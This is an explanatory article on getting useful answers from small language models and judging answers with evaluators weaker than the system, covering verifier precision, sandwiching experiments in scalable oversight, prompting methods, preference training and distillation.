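# Getting Useful Answers from Weak Models and Judging Answers with an Evaluator Weaker than the System

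## Weak models, weak evaluators and how a verdict can be wrong

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use language models to answer questions, write software and draft documents. The models come in many sizes, usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the numerical values that training adjusts. Small models have a few billion parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. A bigger or newer model usually gives better answers and costs more to run.

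That spread in ability creates two problems. Someone using a small model still wants useful answers from it, and the person or model checking answers may be less able than the system that wrote them. Both problems arise when a user asks a small model the same question many times and needs a checker to pick one answer.

### What "weak" means

A weak model is less capable at the task than the model it is compared with, usually because it is smaller or older. GPT-4 was the strong model in most experiments in 2023, but it would be the weak one in almost any experiment now.

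Whether a model is weak depends on the task as much as on the model it is compared with. Suppose a small model cannot write a function that merges overlapping calendar appointments. It can still be adequate at checking a test result that includes the expected output. If the appointments were 9 to 11 and 10 to 12, the expected output was 9 to 12, and the program returned both appointments unchanged, the model only has to notice that the two outputs differ.

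A weak judge is a model or person that evaluates a system's answers but is less able to do the task than the system is. The capability gap is the difference in task performance between the two. The calendar case shows that a judge can still be right despite this gap, because it only has to check the answer rather than do the task itself.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, three models checked the individual steps of their own solutions. Each agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right when writing them. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the models did better than a checker that approves every step, which is a weak baseline. Such a checker would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were correct, so its score would equal the share the model got right.

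Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of graphs, which are networks of points connected by lines. Anyone can produce two graphs that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of lines, but deciding whether an arbitrary pair differs can be much harder. In general, a question with more correct answers is easier to answer, but checking an answer to it is no easier.

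People can be weak judges for reasons other than lack of skill. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) calls the weakness of software users "situational" because many lack the time or patience to spell out what they want or to read everything the model produced.

### Correct, useful and convincing

An answer is correct if it agrees with the ground truth, which comes from an answer key, a complete test suite or a trusted expert. It is useful if it gives the person who asked what they needed. It is convincing if the evaluator approves of it. Answers often have some of these properties but not others.

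*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Two models correctly answered a multiple-choice question by choosing the option that the money supply increases when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The follow-up task was to give three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained for conversation, repeated that the money supply would increase, which was true but useless. Vicuna-13B, a version of the same model that the researchers had trained for conversation, gave a tidy list covering interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer and called it "relevant and accurate".

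Vicuna's answer was not accurate. In its first example, mortgage and car-loan rates go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but bond purchases ordinarily push interest rates down. GPT-4 was probably right that Vicuna's answer was the better of the two. But the error was convincing, and a reader who trusted the verdict would have believed that bond purchases raise interest rates.

Likewise, a program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for any colleague to maintain. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a survey of models as judges of software, lists readability and usefulness among the qualities that tests miss and a model judge can rate.

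A judge's verdict shows only whether the answer convinced the judge. How reliably it indicates correctness or usefulness depends on the judge, the task and the system that wrote the answer, and has to be measured.

### Why people use weak models and weak judges

The case for small models is mostly practical. The arithmetic needed to produce each word grows with the number of parameters the model uses, so a small model is cheaper to run and usually faster. It may also fit on a laptop or phone, where it works without an internet connection and private text stays on the device.

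People also use weak judges because of cost. Human raters are slow and expensive, and so are the largest models when there are enough answers to judge. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, point out that a large judge may become prohibitively expensive for someone with millions of generated functions to assess.

When a laboratory finishes its most capable model, every other model it could use as a judge is weaker, and on some tasks no single human expert is good enough either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this by having specialists rule out wrong answers, which they may still be able to do when they cannot name the right one. The method estimates a system's accuracy from many such exclusions.

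The remaining use of a weak evaluator is to rehearse scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems well when they outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. People may one day have to do this, and nobody can run the real experiment in advance. Researchers can study a small version by having a weak judge assess a stronger system on questions where somebody else knows the right answers and can check the judge's verdicts.

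### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such rehearsals, called sandwiching. The model knows more about the task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliably good work out of the model using the method the researchers are testing, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts check the result. If the non-experts did well, the method might also work where no experts exist.

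*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version run at the AI company Anthropic. People simply chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and then chose an answer. One group worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story. Answer keys took the place of the experts.

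On MMLU, people alone scored 57%. The model alone also scored 57%, or 66% with the best prompting the researchers tried. People working with the model scored 75%, compared with a published estimate of 90% for experts. The pattern was the same on the story questions, where people alone scored 49%, the model at its best scored 67%, and people working with the model scored 77%.

Several features of the experiment make the method look better than it is or limit what the results can show. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer of a superhuman system could. The researchers also excluded one participant from each group of five because those two beat the model unaided and so were not weak judges. That is defensible, but it leaves results from only eight people. The participants' combined vote was also overconfident. On MMLU questions where it reached the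 maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that on MMLU, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the original gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This strategy beats either the person or the model working alone, yet it involves no checking of the model's answers. It stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

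Recchia and colleagues chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, because the participants would know very little about them. Each of 192 people answered four questions, and the model's own answer was right on exactly three of them. The participants' accuracy was 55% at first, not much better than guessing, and rose to 71% after they talked to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. They did have some ability to tell when the model was wrong, since they moved about half as far towards its answer in those cases, measured on the study's log-odds scale.

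Researchers have since replaced more of the people with models. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the non-experts with weaker models, to save money and run experiments faster, and used answer keys instead of experts. The 2026 study of software users, by Zhou, Xi and colleagues, applied the design to website specifications. Compared with coding tools that asked no questions, a method that walks the user through a series of small multiple-choice decisions raised the share of requirements met from 48% to 67% with GPT-5, and from 60% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In these main results, one model played the user and another did the expert's checking, so the figures depend on how well each imitates a person.

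These oversight protocols are still at the research stage. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

### The forms of verdict

A judge can score a single answer, say 7 out of 10, or accept or reject it. It can also choose the better of two answers or declare a tie.

Choosing between two answers is often easier than scoring one, because small differences are easier to see side by side. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring avoids this growth, although Zheng and colleagues note that scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. An answer can also win a pairwise comparison when both answers are wrong.

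Someone about to act on an answer needs a verdict that accepts or rejects it. A score becomes such a verdict once the user sets a threshold and accepts every answer above it. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but also rejects more correct ones.

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. Verifiers include model judges, human reviewers and unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one. Unit tests can give wrong verdicts, even though they are often considered objective. Crupi and colleagues inspected a benchmark of 460 programming problems before using it. For 59 problems, the official solution failed its own tests. For another 27, a function that did nothing, or only returned a placeholder such as zero, passed.

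### One hundred answers

Two rates describe how an accept-or-reject verifier behaves: the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The user usually wants to know precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

If 30 of 100 answers are correct, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 accepts 27 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1, it also accepts 7 of the 70 wrong answers. The user receives 34 answers, and 27 of them are correct.

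| False positive rate | Correct answers accepted (of 30) | Wrong answers accepted (of 70) | Total accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 7 | 34 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 35 | 62 | 44% |

In the second row the judge recognises correct answers exactly as well as before. Only its treatment of wrong answers has changed, and now most of what it accepts is wrong. Writing $T$ for the true positive rate, $F$ for the false positive rate and $c$ for the share of answers that are correct to begin with,

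$$\text{precision} = \frac{T c}{T c + F(1-c)}$$

A false positive rate of 0.5 is plausible. Crupi and colleagues gave eight models a description of a function and a candidate implementation, without test results, and asked whether the code was correct. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted about half of the wrong implementations. Several of the smaller models could barely do the task.

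A judge's false positive rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger one. The paper's explanation is that weak models contradict themselves in ways a checker can spot, while a strong model that makes an early mistake reasons coherently from it.

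Precision also depends on $c$. If the first judge in the table grades answers to a harder set of questions, and only 10 in 100 are correct, it accepts 9 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. Its precision drops to 50%, even though the judge has not changed.

The opposite case, where a poor judge looks good, is easier to miss. Suppose a strong model gets 80 answers in 100 right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 83% of the wrong ones. Precision is then 81%, which is higher than anything in the table but only one point above the 80% that accepting every answer unread would give.

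Whether wrongly rejecting an answer does more harm than wrongly accepting one depends on how many candidate answers each question has. If there is only one, rejecting it when it is correct leaves the user with nothing. If there are dozens, the user can lose some correct ones as long as those the verifier accepts are reliable. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes this argument for putting precision first when there are many samples, and adds that weak verifiers often have high false positive rates.

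## Prompting a small model for a useful answer

A prompt is the text a model reads before it starts to write. It doesn't change the model's parameters, also called weights, but it can make a large difference to the answer by showing the model what sort of answer to write and supplying material it lacks, such as a document or a plan.

### Making a base model answer

A base model is a model that has only learned to continue text. If a user asks for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because questions often come in lists. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual failures: the model repeats the question, invents more questions, adds background, or gives a rambling answer.

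Most small models now also come in an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions, so few users run into this problem. The base-model experiments are still worth knowing because they relied on the prompt alone to get the model to follow instructions.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question. Each shows a person talking with a polite, accurate assistant, so the most likely continuation after the new question is another helpful reply. The software stops the output once the model starts to write the person's next line.

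The researchers tried the script on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They wrote about 200 pairs of replies and checked whether each model favoured the better one. The script raised the scores, more for large models than for small ones. It made the smaller models worse on two sets of programming problems, but improved the 13-billion and 52-billion models. The researchers presume the script confused the small models.

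People who chatted with the two largest models somewhat preferred the full script to a version with a single conversation. The researchers didn't test the models without a script, because they expected an unprompted model to lose the dialogue format. They also trained the scripted behaviour into the model, which saves the space the script takes up.

Lin and colleagues used a much shorter prompt of 1,011 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their method, URIAL, describes how an assistant should behave and then gives three example questions with answers. Each answer addresses the question in a friendly way, lists numbered points where that suits the question, and ends with a short summary.

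GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored safety. Llama-2-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 2.90 when the prompt only marked where the question ended and the answer began. It averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. The version trained for conversation scored 4.47.

The factuality score rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although the model had learned no new facts. Some of that gain is probably real, since an answer that drifts into new questions contains few correct statements, but some may come from GPT-4 giving higher scores to tidy lists.

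Lin and colleagues had reason to think so little text would be enough. They took answers from the conversational version of Llama-2-7B and checked what the base model would have written at each position. The base model's first choice matched the conversational model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank". The comparison slightly overstates the base model's ability, because at every position it was given the conversational model's answer up to that point.

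*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a question and its follow-up out of 10. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.13 with URIAL, while its instruct version averaged 8.00. The gap was wider on the follow-up than on the first question, with follow-up scores of 5.31 and 7.73. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and examples with a follow-up raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

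Some of URIAL's success also came from its settings, which always pick the most probable next token and penalise repetition. With those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The style of the examples also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the example questions and kept only the answers, the score hardly changed. When they swapped in answers from unrelated kinds of task, it fell to 4.13, lower than with no examples.

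A later method, *RIDE* (2025), chooses and restyles the examples more systematically. With it, the base version of Mistral-7B beat the first instruct version on three datasets. The base model with URIAL had also nearly matched that instruct version on MT-Bench, but the second instruct version was more than a point ahead of its own base model with URIAL, so the first may have been easy to beat.

### Writing out the steps

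A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this with eight worked examples. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The example shows that the cans hold 6 balls and then adds 5 and 6 to get 11, whereas a direct example would give only the final number.

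Written steps act as working memory. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to finish a long calculation before the answer begins. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations on LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model. Having the model write a row of dots instead of the steps gave no gain, so extra computation alone was not the cause. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave no gain either.

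In 2022 the method worked only in large models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% at 540 billion parameters and from 9.6% to 29.9% at 62 billion. At 8 billion, accuracy fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, were poor at arithmetic, and often repeated themselves without reaching an answer. Even the 62-billion-parameter model, when asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24.

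That is no longer true of models this small. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave the same prompts to three instruct models from 2024. The table gives the percentage correct, first for direct answers and then for answers with steps.

| Model | Word problems (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 → 91.1 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 45.7 |
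| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 → 73.6 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 51.8 → 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9 → 93.8 | 82.0 → 84.4 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

On word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model with steps did far better than the 32-billion-parameter model without them. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt is unlikely to gain 68 points, though. Kurtulush capped direct answers at 32 tokens on this test, which kept the models from writing steps, whereas a current model will often write some without being told to. Steps added little on exam questions, because most of those questions test knowledge, which writing more does not supply.

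The code results need more caution. It is odd that the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one when answering directly. The paper's low rate of format errors also does not cover the code test, so the smaller model may have lost marks for how it laid out its programs.

PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model are about the same size, so the difference on word problems must come mostly from training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that chain-of-thought prompting works on increasingly small models, partly because developers now fine-tune models for it.

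### Models trained to reason

Some developers train a model to reason at length before it answers. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters with this thinking mode on and off. On simple reasoning tasks, thinking helped most in models below roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Size still matters among reasoning models. In *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026), Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-8B on reasoning benchmarks.

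Prompting a model to think before it replies does not always substitute for training it to do so. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), an instruction to plan before replying made Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct worse, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to think beat it.

Longer reasoning often goes with worse answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, got 91.1% right in the third-shortest group and 24.4% in the longest. Larger models can show the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 44.4%, though Qwen3-30B-Thinking's barely changed.

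A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), finds across many studies that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. The length may not cause the errors, since hard problems produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so cutting the reasoning short may not help. *ThinknCheck* (2026) makes this point about a 1-billion-parameter model that checks claims against documents and also did best at middling lengths. A user can still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning, and ask again or take a vote over several answers.

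### An illustration: how much leave is left?

In this invented example, Ana joined a company on 1 April and works three days a week. She has taken 6 days of leave and wants to know how many she has left this year.

If she asks a small model the question directly, she might get the answer that employees usually get 20 days, so she has 14 left. The model has no information from the company's handbook, and its answer doesn't account for her hours or start date.

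The handbook gives full-time staff, who work five days a week, 30 days a year. Part-time staff get a share in proportion to their working days. People who join during the year get one twelfth of their allowance for each month they work. With the handbook in the prompt and no other help, the model might subtract 6 from 30 and answer 24. So the prompt also sets out a fixed sequence of steps:

1. Copy the sentence that gives the full-time allowance.
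2. Copy the rules for part-time staff and for people who join during the year.
3. Write down how many days a week Ana works and how many months she will work this year.
4. Write the calculation and send it to a calculator.
5. Reply with a number of days, or with "not in the handbook" if the first two steps found nothing.

The third step should give 3 days and 9 months. The calculation is then

$$30 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{9}{12} - 6 = 7.5$$

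Ana has seven and a half days left. The handbook supplied the missing knowledge, the calculator did the arithmetic, and the steps supplied instructions and working memory. The model can still make a mistake. If it counts 8 months, the calculator returns 6 and the reply looks just as good, but Ana can now find the mistake by reading one line.

### Splitting the task

Even a good plan is hard to carry out for long. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one error ruins the result. It then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to one half gives

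$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of failing within about 7 steps, while one that gets 99% right takes about 69 steps to reach the same odds. Two models that look almost equally good on single steps can therefore differ greatly on long tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), who give this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also tested the ability to follow a plan separately from the ability to make one. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below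 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

The assumption of independent errors was too optimistic. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. When the record was fully corrected, the models did much better at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. For a small model without such reasoning, it makes sense to keep the running total in ordinary software and include in each call only the information needed for the next step.

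The number of steps may matter less than what each step involves. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), sixteen open models worked through logical chains of up to 128 steps, and length alone caused no early failure. One 8-billion-parameter reasoning model fell to 70% accuracy on the longest chains, but most models could follow them to the end. Models may have failed much sooner at keeping a running total because it also requires arithmetic.

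A fixed sequence also works only for questions its author foresaw. If Ana had changed her hours in July, the third step would not have accounted for the change.

### Supplying documents

Retrieval, which means looking up documents and adding them to the prompt, supplies knowledge, but the model still has to find the answer in the text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave small models passages containing the answers to questions they had got wrong. Under the same prompt, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters then answered 10.0%, 12.8% and 14.6% of these questions correctly, and a model with 360 million parameters answered none correctly.

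The passages also made the 7-billion-parameter model get wrong 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. It had answered only 18.5% of all the questions correctly on its own, so the passages still raised its overall accuracy, but only by about 4 percentage points.

These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey counted only exact matches, and accepting partial or wordy answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The choice of passages is a bigger problem, because a passage qualified if it contained the words of the correct answer. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 76% of the questions had a qualifying passage. Many of those passages must mention the right name or date in an unrelated context, so no model could learn the answer from them.

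The harm is harder to explain, because a good reader ignores a useless passage. In a pilot with 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% with no passages and 12.0% with passages from an ordinary search. When the prompt told it to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5%. Retrieval is more likely to help when somebody has checked that the document is the right one, as in Ana's case.

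### Calculators and fixed formats

A calculator can make up for a model's weak arithmetic, but only if the model writes the right equation. In the 2022 experiments, Wei and colleagues used a program to calculate the equations in the models' written steps. This raised the accuracy of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 19.1% to 42.7% on a set of mostly easy word problems, but only from 4.4% to 6.9% on the harder GSM8K. Most of the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem.

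Small models also fail by giving answers in an unusable form. Specifying a fixed format prevents this, but it can conflict with a request for reasoning. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) tried step-by-step prompts on nine models. On a multiple-choice test about court rulings, seven scored lower, with drops ranging from 8.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 37.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's hypothesis is that they lost track of the answer format while reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B also lost 28.7 points on code in Kurtulush's test, which makes a formatting failure there more plausible.

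On a task about contracts, the same change of prompt raised Nemotron's score by 43.8 points. When it answered directly, the model had often produced replies that the scoring program could not read. A simple way to get both reasoning and a readable answer is to let the model reason freely, then ask for only the option letter in a second call. Software can also block any token that would break the format, which guarantees a readable answer, though it may still be wrong.

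### Letting the model decline

An instruction that lets the model say "I don't know" is useful only if the model can recognise when to say it. The evidence on small models is thin. In Pandey's test, refusals to answer made up 20% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failures, 7% of the 3-billion model's and 24% of the 7-billion model's. Pandey attributes the 3-billion model's lower share to differences in training rather than size. He counts every refusal as an error because the passage contained the answer, but declining was right where the answer's words appeared in an unrelated context.

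Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer them all. When it is allowed to decline, it skips 20 of the 40 questions it got wrong and 6 of the 60 it got right. It now gives 74 answers, of which 54 are correct, so precision rises from 60% to 73%. If it skipped 26 questions at random, precision would stay at about 60% and the user would get fewer answers. Ana's company could find out whether its model skips questions selectively or at random by deleting the leave rules from the handbook and asking again.

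## Training a small model to give useful answers

Training changes a model's weights, so its effect lasts, whereas a user has to send a prompt again with every question. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The examples can come from people or from a larger model.

### Learning from people's examples and preferences

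Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on instructions paired with good responses, while preference training uses people's choices between responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI combined the two to turn GPT-3, a base model from 2020, into InstructGPT.

About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts answered in this way. The contractors also ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which gives a response a number that predicts how well people will like it. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training makes this quantity small:

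$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being the one a labeller prefers, and a response that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved away from its earlier behaviour, because heavy training on the score alone tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to preserve the model's existing skills.

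Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. At that size, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

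GPT-3 often failed as base models usually do, by continuing the prompt instead of doing the task. In one example that Ouyang and colleagues picked as an illustration, someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories, while the large InstructGPT wrote the story. When only one response is an attempt at the task, a labeller will prefer it no matter which model knows more.

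The small InstructGPT scored far below the large GPT-3 on tests with answer keys. On HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.9% before tuning and 55.2% after, while GPT-3 scored 78.1%. On SQuAD, a reading test, tuning lowered the small model's score from 52.0 to 45.5. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a test in which models of about these sizes had to remove offensive words from a sentence after written feedback. The small InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time, and the large GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time.

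The choice of prompts probably helped the small model too. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only about 15% were questions to answer from memory or from a supplied text. The labellers' verdict is good evidence that the small model was more useful for what these customers wanted, but very little evidence of what the model knew.

Even after preference training, InstructGPT also made some odd errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the large model answered that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few of the training prompts contained false premises.

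Later training has done better on this problem, but knowledge still doesn't improve along with preference scores. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen3-32B before and after the general training stages that followed reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model's score on a private set of questions with false premises rose from 50.4 to 68.1. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges which of two responses is better, it rose from 86.8 to 93.8. Its score on a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions fell from 91.4 to 90.9, and its score on competition mathematics fell by about two points.

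### Learning from a larger model

Human-written examples are expensive, but a larger model can write them instead. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on the outputs or token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher).

The simplest method trains the student on the teacher's finished answers. The developer sends the teacher a set of questions, saves the answers, and may throw out the wrong ones. The student then learns to predict each remaining answer token by token. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher is a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes training on such a fixed set as the most common method.

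A finished answer shows only one token at each position, but the teacher had a probability for every possible token. In the last section, the correct answer to Ana's question about leave was 9 months. At the position of the number, the teacher might assign 90% to "9", 8% to "nine" and almost nothing to "8". A student trained on these probabilities learns that "nine" is also acceptable and "8" is not. To use this method, the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities. The method is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens, as *OPRD* (2026) assumes.

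Context distillation is a variant in which the teacher and the student start as the same model, but only the teacher gets a long prompt before the question. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and afterwards it behaves as if the prompt were there. Askell and colleagues used it to train their script of 14 conversations into a model. Ana's company could do the same with its leave instructions, but it would have to retrain the model whenever the rules changed.

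In all of these methods, the student is trained on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If the student wrongly writes that there are 8 months from April to December, its training text may have no example of how to continue after such a mistake. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals, mistakes in the earlier text led to more mistakes later, which suggests that this difference matters.

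On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student generates new answers as it improves, so the training data keeps reflecting its current mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out the objective. Let $\hat y$ be an answer that the student $\pi_\theta$ writes to a question $x$. At position $t$, the student gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q_t(v)$. Training minimises

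$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right]$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the student gives "8" a probability of 80% and "9" a probability of 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The sum is about 1.36. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the sum drops to about 0.04. In practice, developers save computation by comparing only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities.

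On-policy distillation also shows the student where it went wrong, by giving a large correction at the "8" and small ones elsewhere. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would give Ana's whole answer a zero because the final number was wrong, even though the student had copied the handbook's rules correctly.

An early experiment tested the benefit of training on the student's own attempts without a larger teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the teacher and student were both FLAN-T5-Large, a small model that Google released in 2022. The teacher, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the GSM8K word problems, got 20.5% of them right, and the student started at 14.4%. Training on the student's own answers worked better than ordinary distillation on a fixed set of answers, and the distilled students surpassed the teacher.

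### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

The smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned in two phases. They trained first on finished answers from larger Qwen3 models, written with and without long reasoning, and then on their own attempts, with Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter model as teacher. The first phase gave them basic reasoning skills, without which many of their attempts would presumably have been too poor to learn much from. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also handle images.

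Yang, Li and colleagues compared this second phase with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had finished the first phase, and used only mathematics and code questions. The table gives scores in percent and computing time in GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

| | First phase only | Then reinforcement learning | Then on-policy distillation |
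|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours for the second phase | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the computation. However, the 1,800 hours presumably don't include training the teacher, which itself went through reinforcement learning. A developer would need to count that extra computation only if they didn't already have a teacher.

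The report's claim about exploration looks weaker. It is based on the share of problems the student solves at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised this share from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each test has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem per test.

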